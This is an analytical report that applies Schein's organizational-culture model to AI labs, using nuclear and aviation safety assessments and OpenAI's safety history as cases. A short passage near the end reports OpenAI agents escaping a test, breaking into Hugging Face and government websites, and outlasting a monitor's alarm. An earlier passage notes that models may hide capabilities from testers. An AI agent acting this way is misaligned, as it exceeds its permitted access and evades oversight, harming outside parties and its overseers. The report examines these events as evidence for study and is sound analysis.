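# Edgar Schein's model of organizational culture applied to AI labs

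## Schein's three levels of culture and how he used them

Edgar Schein (1928–2023) was a Swiss-born American psychologist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, best known for his three-level model of organizational culture. Artifacts are what an observer can see or hear in an organization, such as its products, documents, routines and behavior. Espoused values are what members and leaders say the organization values, and the reasons they give for its conduct. Basic underlying assumptions are beliefs that members no longer debate because acting on them has worked, and Schein held that these are what drive behavior. Specialists in nuclear power and aviation have used the model to think about safety. It is also relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems and publish commitments about doing so safely. Anyone can read those commitments,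 but the assumptions behind the companies' decisions are much harder to identify.

Schein came to these ideas through consulting. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an early maker of interactive computers, asked him to help its top managers communicate better. For months he suggested that they listen more and interrupt less. They called the advice helpful and lengthened some of their meetings, but they kept interrupting. At Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss chemical company, he wrote memos about promising innovations and asked his contact to pass them around, but the contact never did. Schein tells both stories in the fourth edition (2010) of *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, first published in 1985. He gave a shorter account of the model in *Organizational Culture* (1990), an article for *American Psychologist*. There he also defended consulting as a research method, arguing that a client who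 wants help will show a consultant things that an academic visitor would never see. He admitted that the results lack the breadth of an ethnography and the rigor of a statistical test.

### The definition

Schein complained that people had come to use "culture" for everything from common habits to whatever new values senior managers wanted to instill. He defined it more narrowly, as a pattern of basic assumptions that a particular group invented, discovered or developed as it learned to cope with the problems of external adaptation and internal integration. These assumptions have worked well enough for the group to consider them valid, so its members teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel in relation to those problems.

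A group can have a culture only if it has enough stability and common history for its members to have learned something together. Schein expected that some organizations with high turnover would have no overall culture. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and both have grown fast, so it is an open question how far either meets this condition. External adaptation means agreeing on a mission, on goals and the means to them, on how to measure results, and on what to do after a failure. Internal integration means agreeing on a common language, on who belongs and who holds power, on how close colleagues may be, on what earns reward or punishment, and on how to think about things that nobody can control. The group itself judges what has "worked well enough", and it can be wrong about why it succeeded.

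Schein deliberately leaves behavior out of his definition of culture. He imagines a group whose members all cower before a large, loud leader. The cowering is cultural if they learned it together, but each of them may just be reacting to the noise. Behavior also depends on the immediate situation, so a pattern of behavior is not enough to show that people share an assumption.

### Three levels and the evidence for each

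Schein's levels describe how visible something is. An observer can collect artifacts by visiting, watching and reading, but interpreting them is harder. Schein points out that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs, while the Mayan ones were tombs and temples. Observers who guess at the meaning of artifacts tend to project their own background onto them. For example, someone who associates informality with slacking will conclude that a relaxed office is inefficient.

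To learn a group's espoused values, a researcher has to ask people why they do what they do. Open-ended interviews suit this level. Schein thought questionnaires were less useful because whoever writes one must decide in advance what matters. The researcher then has to sort the answers, since some stated values match what people do, while others are aspirations or rationalizations. Some are also hard to reconcile, as when a company promises both the highest quality and the lowest cost. Hewlett-Packard's "HP Way" promised consensus and teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

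Basic assumptions take the most work to uncover, requiring long observation, pointed questions, and members willing to analyze themselves. One sign of an assumption is that nobody argues about it. People can agree to disagree about a value, but a person who does not share a basic assumption strikes the group as foreign or crazy. For example, Schein says that engineers find it inconceivable to deliberately design something unsafe.

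Each of these assumptions began as somebody's proposal. Suppose sales fall at a young company and a manager says it must advertise more. Her colleagues have never faced this situation, so they treat her claim as an opinion they can dispute. If they follow her advice, sales recover, and everyone credits the advertising, they come to share her belief. If advertising keeps working, they stop discussing it and eventually forget they were ever unsure. If a newcomer then suggests cutting the advertising budget in a bad year, colleagues will probably question the newcomer's judgment instead of considering the suggestion.

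This route depends on results that the group can check. Schein notes that the link between strategy and performance may be too hard to prove, and that moral beliefs may not be testable at all. Such beliefs can still become established through what he calls social validation, in which members reinforce one another and a belief survives because it reduces their uncertainty, whether or not it affects their performance. This matters for AI companies because some of their most important beliefs about safety concern systems that nobody has built yet.

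An established assumption also affects how people interpret what they see. When an employee sits quietly at a desk, managers who assume that employees are lazy will see loafing, while managers who assume that employees are motivated will see thinking. Both groups will feel that their view has been confirmed. Schein argued that culture is so hard to change because questioning an assumption makes people anxious, so they often prefer to distort the evidence.

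### The Action Company and the Multi Company

The 1990 article describes two companies under invented names, and their details match DEC and Ciba-Geigy. The "Action Company" is a fast-growing technology manufacturer that its founder still runs after roughly 30 years. A visitor finds open offices, no reserved parking or executive dining room, people staying late, and a lot of fighting in meetings. Employees say that their fast-moving field requires hard work, innovation and rapid solutions, and that everyone has to contribute as much as they can. They also say that when someone fails at a task, the company finds them another one.

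Those reasons explain the long hours well enough, but not the fighting or why it seems to do so little damage. When Schein pushed further, he arrived at four connected assumptions. The first is that individuals are the source of all good ideas. The second is that the only way to find out whether an idea is true is to have committed people attack competing ideas until one survives, and that nobody will properly carry out a decision unless the debate has convinced them of it. The third is that each person must "do the right thing" even if that means disobeying the boss. The fourth is that the company is a family whose members will protect one another after a mistake, which makes it bearable to live by the other three.

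This also explains why his advice at DEC had failed. The managers believed they were discovering the truth, and politeness was beside the point. Schein became more useful when he wrote their ideas on the flip chart as they came. If someone interrupted, he could ask the first speaker to restate the idea. The managers took to this readily because it helped them do what they were already trying to do.

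The "Multi Company," Ciba-Geigy, was a century-old European chemical firm. A visitor would find private offices, titles, a dress code, punctuality, courteous meetings and almost no communication between divisions. The stated value was different. Everyone agreed in principle that more communication across divisions would help innovation, and they encouraged Schein to keep helping. Yet managers who received a memo from him in person rarely passed it on, even when they thought it was on target. Schein eventually uncovered the assumption that a manager's job is private turf, like a home. Sending a manager unrequested information was like walking in uninvited, and it implied that the manager did not already know their own business. Employees also assumed that truth comes from scientific research and from senior, better-educated people, and that juniors should carry out a decision once their seniors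 have reached it.

People at both firms thought of the company as a family. At the Action Company, this meant that members could fight with colleagues or have bad ideas and still belong. Multi Company employees were expected to obey as children obey their parents, and they gave loyalty and compliance in exchange for economic security. An analyst who looked only at espoused values would have recorded "family" for both companies and missed the difference. Similarly, two AI companies may both use the word "safety" in their documents but mean different things by it.

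Based on his analysis of Action Company, Schein warned that as the firm grew, its decisions might become too slow, individual autonomy might turn destructive, and the family feeling might fade once people no longer knew each other. Much of this happened at DEC. According to Schein's chapter *How Founders/Leaders Create Organizational Cultures*, from the 2010 edition of the book, the way founder Ken Olsen ran the company brought more than thirty years of dramatic growth. Then staff had less time to negotiate and knew each other less well, group decisions no longer held, and a growing number of staff saw the company as chaotic. Compaq bought it in the late 1990s. This supports the model, but it is a single case, and Schein supplied both the diagnosis and the account of what followed.

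### How leaders pass assumptions on

A founder's beliefs become a group's assumptions partly because the founder keeps acting on them in front of everyone. Schein calls the ways founders do this "embedding mechanisms." He lists five primary mechanisms and five secondary ones that articulate and reinforce the primary ones.

| Primary mechanisms | Secondary mechanisms |
|---|---|
| What leaders pay attention to, measure and control | The organization's design and structure |
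| How leaders react to critical incidents and crises | Its systems and procedures |
| Deliberate role modeling and coaching | Its physical space, facades and buildings |
| The working criteria for rewards and status | Stories, legends, myths and symbols |
| The working criteria for recruiting, selecting, promoting, retiring and expelling people | Formal statements of philosophy, creeds and charters |

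Schein illustrates a critical incident with a meeting in which a member attacks the leader, the leader hits back, the others stay silent, and the attacker apologizes. Within moments the group has a norm that nobody attacks the leader, and the norm may become an assumption if the pattern recurs. At DEC, Olsen sent questions to groups for debate instead of settling them alone, and he showed displeasure when managers became autocratic. Many interviewers had to approve each applicant, and most of the people who were hired and stayed liked to argue.

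Schein classes formal statements of philosophy as secondary mechanisms. On this view, an observer can learn less about an AI company's culture from its charter than from whom it promotes or how its leaders react when a safety promise becomes hard to keep. However, the charter is the easiest of these for outsiders to obtain.

### From documents to hypotheses

Documents are also hard to classify. Schein's 1990 article lists "statements of philosophy" as artifacts, along with company records and annual reports, but also lists charters and philosophies among the things one studies at the level of values. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), which reviews safety management at the US aviation regulator, classifies mission statements and written policies as espoused values.

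The rest of this report treats a document as an artifact and the statements in it as espoused values. For example, a safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The framework's existence, the date the company revised it, and the removal of a paragraph in that revision are all artifacts. A promise in the framework to delay a dangerous model is an espoused value.

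The company cases will then go through five steps:

1. Record the artifacts, including what the company did as well as what it published.
2. Record the stated values and the reasons that leaders give for their decisions.
3. Find where the artifacts and the stated values conflict.
4. Propose an assumption that would explain the conflict.
5. Name a rival explanation, and the evidence that would decide between the two.

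At Ciba-Geigy, managers said they wanted more communication across divisions (a stated value), but the memos did not circulate (an artifact). The proposed explanation is an underlying assumption that a job is private turf. Another possible explanation is that the memos were no good and people were too polite to say so. The managers who read them called them helpful, which is some evidence against this, though polite people might have said that anyway. A better test would be whether the same managers passed on other unsolicited information that they clearly valued.

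Schein told investigators to look for inconsistencies between what members claim and what an observer has seen, and to investigate them. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014), a paper for a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how he does this in group interviews. He explains the model to selected members, who typically notice for themselves that their conduct does not match their values. At one company that espoused teamwork, groups went through exercises to reach consensus, but their decisions did not last because effective managers made separate deals after the meetings. Asking why revealed the assumption that only individuals can really be accountable.

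The search for a rival explanation is an addition to Schein's procedure, but his own work supports it. *Three Cultures of Management* (1996) describes daily behavior as a compromise between espoused values, deeper assumptions and the immediate requirements of the situation. A company that breaks a promise may be acting on an assumption that contradicts it, or it may have broken the promise reluctantly because of a shortage of money, a competitor's launch or a government order.

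Schein did the later steps with insiders, which he considered essential because only they can bring their own assumptions to the surface. The outsider keeps asking questions until both sides feel they understand more than they did. No one appears to have published a study that applies his full method inside a leading AI company. Someone working from public documents, press reports and former employees' accounts can only propose an assumption, which insiders would still have to confirm or reject.

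### Executives, engineers and operators

A fair objection to Schein's model is that a large organization has no single culture to find. Joanne Martin, an organizational scholar, and her colleagues describe cultures that are differentiated into conflicting subgroups, or fragmented. Schein accepts that many groups never arrive at a clear, consistent set of assumptions. But he also holds that culture formation is "by definition" a striving toward consistency, and a critic could reply that he has built coherence into the concept. He answers the objection more usefully when he describes where an organization's culture usually divides.

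Schein finds three generic subcultures, groups within an organization that have their own shared assumptions. Executives put financial survival first, see business as perpetual war with competitors, and believe that subordinates tell them what they want to hear. Engineers, meaning designers of any technology, like elegant solutions that need no people. They overdesign for safety, but also assume "that which is possible should be done". Operators, who handle day-to-day operations, know that surprises will come however good the rules are, and rely on trust and open communication to deal with them. Executives and engineers take their standards from peers in other organizations, so even if a company's executives learn to think like its operators, their successors will probably undo the change.

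Groups can clash even when everyone acts in good faith. At a large car company, a development team learned to report design problems as soon as they appeared, so that its members could deal with them together. Senior managers saw the problems piling up and decided that the team was out of control. When the team finished well ahead of schedule and at considerably lower cost, the managers credited themselves with restoring order and disbanded the team.

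The scheme needs some care with AI companies. Schein's description of executives fits chief executives who rose through the ranks. He thought founders often keep a broader focus, and founders lead both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also unclear who the operators are when the people who design a model may also run it. By 2014 Schein doubted that one can attribute a single set of safety assumptions even to one organizational unit. Step four therefore has to include a guess about which group holds the proposed assumption, because safety researchers may dispute a belief that the executives share.

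## What safety-culture assessments measure in nuclear power, aviation and AI

The nuclear industry began to talk about safety culture after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In 1991 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organization, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". This definition describes what a good culture achieves but doesn't help anyone find out what culture a particular plant has, so the agency turned to Schein. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), a training guide, adopts his definition and his three levels and gives safety examples for each. Its examples of artifacts include a policy statement, an award ceremony and the story of the day the boss broke his ankle. "Safety is the top priority" is an espoused value. Some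 of the basic assumptions it lists are helpful, such as the belief that accidents are avoidable, while others could do harm, such as the belief that people must take risks to meet their targets.

A plant could easily display the slogan while its control room staff hold the harmful belief. The guide also lists the characteristics of a good safety culture, and the IAEA concedes that most of them belong to Schein's two upper levels because those are easier to see.

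### The IAEA's self-assessment

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) describes a procedure in which a plant assembles a team of typically 8 to 12 people from all levels and functions, including at least one specialist in safety culture. The team collects evidence from documents, questionnaires, observation, focus groups and interviews. They analyze each source separately so that early impressions from one do not influence the analysis of the others. Reviewers identify themes individually before agreeing on a combined set. The team then looks for patterns and contradictions across all five sources.

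The team must finish describing the culture before judging it against five characteristics of a strong safety culture: people clearly recognize safety as a value, leadership for safety is clear, accountability is clear, safety is part of every activity, and learning drives safety. The IAEA insists on this order because thinking about how a plant should be makes it harder for assessors to see how it is.

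Every source has weaknesses. Documents may reveal little about how people think if the plant wrote them mainly to satisfy outsiders. Questionnaire results look more precise than they are, and a response rate below 70% makes them less trustworthy. People behave differently when they are watched, and interviewees may see the interviewer as a representative of management. Even the combined result is an interpretation, and the IAEA says no single interpreter has the right to define the culture.

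A worked example called Plant X shows how to reason from the evidence. The plant's documents describe formal programs for learning from past events, but focus groups and observations suggest that these programs exist more on paper than in practice. In the questionnaire, experienced staff say they feel no need to keep procedures at hand or have a colleague check their work. Employees under 25 think that key information does not reach them, while managers are very confident that it reaches everyone. The team proposes that one assumption explains much of this, namely that expertise and experience are enough to keep the plant safe. People who believe that would see no value in a learning program and would put little effort into it. The team then makes its comparison and concludes that learning at Plant X needs improvement.

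Someone who read only the documents would have counted the learning programs in the plant's favor. But Plant X is a teaching case, so it can't show whether teams using the method find the right assumptions.

### Looking for assumptions at two German plants

Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues (2017), in *Digging deeper!*, tried to build a method that would reach basic assumptions and that plant staff could use themselves. They drew 64 work practices, such as "employees report safety deficiencies", from the literature, a month of observation and 12 interviews. At the first plant, 24 middle managers rated how far each practice was in use, and the researchers kept 54. All staff then received a questionnaire, and 38% completed it. Respondents rated how far the plant followed each practice and how far it ideally should. The researchers found eight cultural gaps, which they defined as practices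 where at least 40% of respondents rated the ideal two or more points above the reality on a seven-point scale.

The last step was to ask why the gaps existed. In 15 interviews, staff drew diagrams of what each gap led to, what made it worse and what compensated for it. In two one-day workshops, 13 participants corrected the diagrams and named 21 assumptions behind them. They then voted on which assumptions were dominant, and six remained.

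One gap concerned the practice "employees are not blamed for reporting errors", where 41% thought the plant fell short. The plant's reporting system promised anonymity and no punishment, and earlier efforts to encourage reporting had mostly focused on changing how staff saw that system. Discussion in the workshops instead pointed to a daily morning meeting, where top managers reviewed the previous day's disturbances and blamed people and departments when an error had gone unreported. Staff summed up the resulting assumptions as "Word goes around who made the error" and "Don't be a jackass". The managers had seen the meeting and the reporting system as separate. Participants proposed adding lessons from the reporting system to the meeting's agenda.

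The second plant is the best argument for going beyond a survey. Schöbel and colleagues found three gaps there, all of which had also appeared at the first plant. One was that staff planning did too little to prevent a loss of skills. At one plant, new employees were taking on extra tasks instead of learning their predecessors' jobs, on the assumption that "We help each other". At the other, people assumed that expert knowledge is hard to pass on and has to be bought, and the plant had trouble hiring outside experts. The problem looked the same in the questionnaires, but a better handover process might have helped at only one of the plants.

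The study has serious limits. Middle managers found it hard to separate what the plant did from what they wished it did. At the second plant, where staff reported fewer gaps, the researchers lowered the threshold from 40% to 35%. The works council objected to collecting personal details, so the questionnaire could not reveal subcultures. Some assumptions held by only one group, such as the shift operators, dropped out when people from every department voted. Most of the evidence that the method works comes from participants' ratings of it. A better test would have been to carry out the planned changes and see what effect they had. But after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the German government decided to close the country's nuclear plants, and willingness to make the changes collapsed.

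### What a survey can reach

The US Federal Aviation Administration started with surveys. In 2022 its Office of Aviation Safety, which certifies aircraft, pilots and mechanics, gave its staff a general-purpose questionnaire about organizational culture. Only 30% responded. Their answers suggested a more passive and defensive organization than senior managers wanted, but some found the questionnaire long and could not see how it related to their work. Drawing conclusions about safety from general working styles also takes a considerable leap, according to *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of the National Academies' report on aviation hazards.

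The agency wrote a new survey for 2023 based on ten traits that the IAEA published in 2020, such as a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns. Each person got 20 questions, which took less than eight minutes on average. The response rate rose to 37%, compared with 70% or more in the US nuclear regulator's own safety culture surveys. Officials at the aviation office concluded that employees feel free to speak up without fear of retribution, and that leaders should explain their decisions better and share more lessons learned.

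The first of those conclusions is the hardest to trust at that response rate, because people who fear retribution have a reason to ignore the survey. Respondents included managers and frontline staff in the same proportions as the workforce, but the 63% who didn't respond may still have felt differently.

Full participation would not have removed the limits of a survey, which the National Academies says can represent culture only at a surface level and at one moment. The National Academies also repeats an earlier judgment that the resulting numbers are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". A survey can record that people rate communication poorly, but not what they assume about who needs to know things. Its main use is to start conversations that might reveal those assumptions.

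### When is it acceptable to break a rule?

Schein objected to lists of safety traits in his 2014 paper for the IAEA. He argued that only a group can have a culture, and that safety is a goal, which a group's assumptions make easier or harder to reach. He called "there must be trust in the organization" a relatively useless criterion, because groups differ in how they handle hierarchy and communication, and safety depends on those details. He would rather have compared how Japanese, French, German and American nuclear plants are actually run. He concluded that there is no ideal safety culture.

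This is awkward for the IAEA, whose method ends by comparing every plant with the same list. Keeping the description separate is a sensible compromise, because a reader who rejects the list can still use the description.

Schein preferred group interviews, and he passed on a technique that his colleague Steve Simon used with unionized workers. Simon asked them three questions:

1. What are some of the important rules about doing this work?
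2. Is it ever acceptable to break these rules, and when?
3. Why is it acceptable in that situation?

Schein says the second question always produces plenty of examples. The third is the important one, because the answers show what the workers believe about the rule. In one New York case, crews working in manholes on a hot day took off their safety glasses because the lenses steamed up and they could not see. In another, hospitals had tried persuasion and rules to make doctors wash their hands more often, with too little success. When somebody sincerely asked groups of doctors why they didn't, the doctors mentioned inconvenience and lost time, and hospitals installed dispensers widely.

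Schein treats explanations such as steamed-up glasses as a deeper layer of the group's culture, but steamed-up glasses would bother people in any culture. Asking for explanations may be most useful for telling a practical obstacle, which better equipment can fix, from a shared belief, which is much harder to change. At a power company, Schein also saw employees break rules because they enjoyed doing a job efficiently and elegantly. That looks more like a shared assumption, and a questionnaire about commitment to safety would probably have missed it.

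### Assessing AI companies from outside

The best-known assessments of AI companies rely mainly on public information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies in the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts then assigned grades, and Anthropic came first overall with a C+.

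The governance domain is the part closest to culture. It covers a company's legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record of handling staff who raise concerns. The institute also scored each whistleblowing policy on 29 points, from anonymous reporting to protection for people who report a breach of the company's safety framework.

| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
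|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 |

A low policy score can mean a bad policy or an unpublished one, because the institute gave zero points wherever it found no information. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for instance by tracking retaliation or asking people who had used them.

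How a company has treated people who spoke up is better evidence of its assumptions than its policy is, because rewards and reactions to crises are among Schein's primary embedding mechanisms. The reviewers found that treatment inconsistent with the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta promises in its policy not to retaliate, yet it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting a critical memoir, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. People at Meta may share an assumption that public criticism is disloyal, or its lawyers may routinely enforce signed agreements, whatever anyone else at the company believes. The index can identify the conflict, but finding out which explanation is right would require asking people at Meta.

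The index reports no whistleblower or retaliation incidents for several of the lowest-graded companies, which could mean that staff have nothing to report or that they are afraid to report problems.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reliance on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Its best-practice standard asks for at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The evidence it lists for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta consists of lawsuits, dismissals, departures, contract terms and public statements, with no such survey. The standard sets no minimum response rate, so a company with the aviation office's 37% response rate could meet it with the agreement of about a quarter of its staff.

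The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also gives examples of a "healthy risk culture" in its Measure 8.3. The index cites one example, telling workers every year about the whistleblower protection policy and making it easy to find, such as on the company's website. An inspector can check this in minutes. These steps would help an employee who didn't know the policy existed, but not one who had seen a colleague punished for using it.

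Safety frameworks are even further from daily conduct. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The governance ratings covered risk culture, audits and board oversight, among other topics. However, the researchers measured whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and they warn that documented commitments may not match what companies do. A high score for risk culture would therefore show that a company has made commitments about its culture, not that the culture is good.

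In their rating, Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can carry on without breaking its word, which makes it harder to find conflicts between its values and its conduct.

### How well nuclear methods fit AI labs

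Schein doubted that methods transfer well even between older industries. He thought a training program that works in construction might be completely useless in a nuclear plant, because each industry's dangers come from the work it does. Stelling and colleagues borrow from nuclear power and aviation but explain why AI is different. Those industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, whereas some AI accidents could be irreversible or global. AI capabilities may also advance before safeguards exist, and a model might hide a dangerous ability from the people testing it.

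These differences affect culture as well as risk management. A lab that has released several models without disaster may come to take for granted that its precautions work, even if it was lucky or its tests missed something. Nuclear operators face a similar problem because serious accidents are rare there too, but they have decades of smaller failures to study.

The nuclear methods also depend on people who know the organization well. At the two German plants, 60% and 68% of questionnaire respondents had worked there for more than ten years. Anthropic is about five years old, so none of its employees could have worked there that long, and few at OpenAI could have.

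The descriptive half of the IAEA's method should carry over to AI labs more easily than its comparison with a norm, because it doesn't require agreement on what a good AI lab looks like. Simon's three questions require even less. An assessor could ask the people who test models before release which checks matter most, when it is acceptable to skip one, and why. The testers would have to trust that nobody could trace their answers to them, and leaving out names may not be enough when only three or four people run a particular test.

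## OpenAI: safety pledges and learning by deployment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over the four years. As Lawfare noted, this was not a trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power.

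### What happened to the 20%

OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, almost immediately after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in the *Fortune* article *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). A few days later, Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

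In the five-step procedure's terms, the promise is an espoused value, and the refused requests and the team's dissolution are artifacts that conflict with it. The refusals are better evidence of the culture than the promise. Making an announcement is easy, but chips were scarce, so giving them to Superalignment meant refusing someone who wanted to train or run a product. Managers faced that choice with every request, and staff could see what they decided. This is why some editions of Schein's book list the way leaders allocate resources as a primary embedding mechanism.

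One possible explanation for the refusals is that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, as Lawfare suggested. A narrower one is that managers took it for granted that safety research can wait unless it improves a product. Most of OpenAI's other safety work at the time made its existing models behave better, which had an obvious business case. The narrower assumption would explain why that work continued to do well while the other kind of safety work struggled.

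There are at least three rival explanations:

- **The wording of the pledge.** The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power over four years. OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of it later, and the team existed for less than a quarter of that time.
- **Internal politics.** In November 2023 Sutskever had joined the board members who briefly removed Altman, and his team may have lost influence as a result.
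- **A general shortage.** ChatGPT's success may have left every research team short of chips.

OpenAI's allocation records could help decide between these explanations. If the refusals became much more common after November 2023, politics would be the better one. If other long-term research teams did just as badly, managers may have favored products over research in general, without singling out safety.

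OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since. Scott Aaronson, who worked on the Superalignment team while on leave from his university, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting up the team and merging it into others. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded a team that studied readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on AGI readiness, resigned and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. More recently, OpenAI replaced Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, with Mia Glaese, who leads both research and safety. Mark Chen, a senior research executive, told WIRED that safety work should be integrated with model development and have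 an earlier role in launch decisions.

Integrating safety staff into other teams could let them influence decisions before those decisions are final, which a separate team often cannot do. But it also means outsiders can no longer compare the promised share of resources with the actual share.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of its foundation and the committee that has final approval over safety decisions, a change that points toward more independent oversight. He wrote at the time that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese article about a later resignation.

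### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a system, finding problems as people use it, and correcting them while building more capable ones. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay on the company's website, Altman argued that people and governments will adapt better to a series of small steps than to one sudden jump. Developers can't foresee every use and misuse of a system, so they have to learn from real ones. If they release weaker systems first, mistakes happen while the stakes are still fairly low, and there are fewer occasions when a developer has only one chance to get things right.

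Altman also said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing systems, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its early caution with GPT-2, a language model it first withheld in 2019, as out of proportion to the model's power. It said it now expects AI to advance continuously, so it can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that OpenAI was rewriting history. In his view, OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each stage. He thought the caution had been reasonable given what people knew in 2019, and he worried that the new account treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming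 evidence of imminent danger.

### Robinson's resignation

On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its current safety framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson accepted that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable.

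Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report, gives more of Robinson's argument. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He thought the debate should go beyond particular rules and laws to the culture inside AI companies, though he concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside them.

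Robinson also wrote that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so the company may have little of the shared history that Schein's model requires. Most of the staff must have joined after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the practice already looked like a success. They may have learned it as the normal way to work without seeing anyone argue for it.

### An assumption or a strategy?

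In Schein's account, an idea becomes an assumption when it seems to work and people then stop questioning it. Iterative deployment has met only the first condition. Someone proposed it, the company tried it, and ChatGPT's success seemed to prove it right, but people still question it. Altman published reasons for the practice and a condition for abandoning it, and Brundage and Robinson disputed it in public. Iterative deployment is therefore better described as a strategy that OpenAI openly argues for than as an assumption.

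However, the strategy depends on the belief that OpenAI will notice any serious failure and be able to correct it in time, and this belief could be an assumption in Schein's sense. According to 新智元, Robinson described a similar belief, a general optimism in Silicon Valley that people can always solve problems once they appear. If he is right, the belief belongs to the occupation more than to one company, and new hires from other technology firms would bring it with them.

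OpenAI's handling of a recent incident provides some evidence. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. According to 新智元, monitoring software raised an alarm about the later failure but did not stop the model, and someone shut down the training run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI also began searching 50 petabytes of records for other unintended activity by its agents. Bot Mutiny put the cost at more than $500,000 a day and reported that the agents had accessed at least six Australian government websites.

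Altman argued for iterative deployment as a way to let society adapt, by releasing products to people who choose to use them. His argument does not cover this incident, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. If OpenAI still treated the break-in as another fault to fix before continuing, it was following its usual practice in a case that the published argument does not support, as one would expect if the belief in iterative deployment had become an assumption.

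But any company would repair its safeguards after a break-in, whatever its staff assumed. It would be more useful to know whether anyone at OpenAI seriously proposed stopping such tests, and how colleagues reacted. Robinson's account suggests that they would have been too busy to discuss it. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Schein would expect colleagues to find Robinson's ideas foreign or crazy if they challenged an assumption, but Robinson doesn't say that they did. Time pressure is therefore a plausible rival explanation, and it may come from competition with other labs.

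### The evidence on OpenAI's side

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to Robinson, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." He also listed stronger security in research and testing, training models to complete tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that catches bad behavior earlier in training. Most of these are better safeguards added after a failure, the pattern Robinson complained about. The claim about holding models back is a more direct answer to that complaint.

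OpenAI had done that in the same week. It shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This is the best evidence against the proposed assumption, because the company gave up a launch to avoid a problem it could have tried to fix later. But it is only one decision, made while OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny, and the delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A delay made without outside scrutiny would be more convincing.

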